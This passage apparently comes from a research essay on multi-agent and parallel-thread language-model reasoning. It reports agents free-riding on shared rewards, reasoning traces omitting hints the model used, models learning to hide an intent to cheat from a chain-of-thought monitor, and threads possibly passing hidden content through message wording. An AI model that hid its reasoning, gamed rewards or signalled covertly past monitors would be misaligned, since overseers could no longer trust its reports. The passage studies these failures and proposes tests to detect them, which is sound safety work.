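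To measure an agent's influence, the team blocked all attention to the text of one turn and calculated how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. They measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They compared an untrained pair of agents, a pair trained with ReMA, and a ReMA pair whose instructions discouraged empty or trivial replies.

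In the untrained pair, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent came to dominate. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or summarized or copied what the other agent had written. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training, 74.4% after it and 75.6% with the stricter instructions. The score after training was three problems out of 500 lower than the score before it, and six lower than the score with the stricter instructions, so the change in influence is much clearer evidence of laziness than the change in accuracy.

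Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides each run's learning signal by its number of turns, so that among equally rewarded runs, the update usually favors the shorter one. Blank and trivial replies tend to go with fewer turns. Their own method removes this division, rewards influential turns and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. The ordinary team was therefore worse than one agent working alone. (As printed, the influence formula gives lower scores to turns that make the next turn more likely, probably because of a sign error.)

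The finding does not transfer directly to forked threads, because a blank turn changes what the other agent does next, whereas an isolated thread affects nothing until the join. Systems with forked threads also don't generally divide the signal by the number of turns. But their threads share one reward, and Zhang's survey lists free-riding as a recurring failure under shared rewards.

This measure would be easy to apply to parallel threads. Researchers could block the parent's attention to one thread's text after the join and measure how the parent's next-token predictions change, without generating new text. Like deletion, the test would understate the importance of a thread that has a duplicate, since the parent loses little when it still has the other copy. It could also detect changes in wording that don't affect the answer.

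### Can a reader trust the message?

A fork message is written before the thread starts and helps cause what the thread does, but it can still be an inaccurate description of the work if the thread ignores it. The return summary is written after the work and can leave out or be wrong about what the thread did.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gives evidence that ordinary reasoning traces often omit information the model used. Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

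Reading a trace can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to check another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it had the written reasoning, and 60% when it had only the actions and outputs. But when the team penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing the intention down. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

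The second study is a reason to read a thread's full text rather than rely on its fork message and summary. It also suggests that training on the blind-matching test is risky, because a model rewarded for threads that match their messages might learn to repeat a message's vocabulary while working on something else. The test is more reliable as a check on a finished model.

The hint experiment could be repeated on a thread with few changes. Researchers could place a wrong intermediate result in one thread's context, select the runs in which it changed the thread's answer, and check how often the thread's summary mentioned it. A low rate would mean that a parent reading only summaries usually could not trace the error. The existing figures come from single traces with planted hints and don't predict that rate.

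### Opaque partitions and hidden communication

An opaque partition concerns which thread does what, whereas *hidden communication* concerns how information travels, for example when the word order of a fork message conveys something to the thread that its ordinary meaning does not. Either can occur without the other. Learned habits tied to thread numbers could lead threads to cover regions that nobody can describe, even if no message has secret content. Messages could also openly assign positive and negative x while their phrasing carried a partial result.

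An opaque partition and hidden communication also require different tests. Evidence for an opaque partition would require a large loss in the copying test, blind matching near chance, and the failure of further attempts to find a description that predicts new runs. To look for hidden communication, researchers could have another model paraphrase every fork message and return before any thread uses it. If the score fell from a hypothetical 80% to 79%, that would be reassuring, while a fall to 65% would suggest that the exact wording mattered. A large fall might also occur because the paraphrases lost a number or a condition, so a reader should first check that they preserve the stated content.

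Isolated threads cannot communicate directly before the join, so any hidden content would have to pass through the parent. Agents that share files, as Kimi K2.5's subagents may, could also pass hidden content through those files.

The published results for the systems covered here demonstrate neither an opaque partition nor hidden communication. Jia and colleagues' forking tokens might be an opaque partition, but no one has yet run a deletion or copying test on them. Threads that depart from their outlines are not evidence of hidden communication, since a model that follows instructions poorly would produce the same traces.

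### Useful without a name

A division of work can be useful even if nobody can name its parts, as the unnamed groups of training traces from Wu and colleagues suggest. Databases, for example, often decide which server stores a record by using a hash function, a formula that scrambles the record's key into a number. There may be no sensible description of what the third server contains, but every record has one place and the servers share the load. The equal-compute, deletion and copying tests don't require names for the parts, so they can show that such a division helps.

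This reply is right about performance, but anyone with the hash function can work out where a record belongs and check that none is missing, which an opaque partition of threads doesn't allow. Researchers might make a similar check possible for threads by training a small model to predict, from the problem and the thread's number or message, which cases each thread will cover, and then testing it on new problems. If its predictions held up, an auditor could use them to find gaps and overlaps without being able to describe any thread's job in words.
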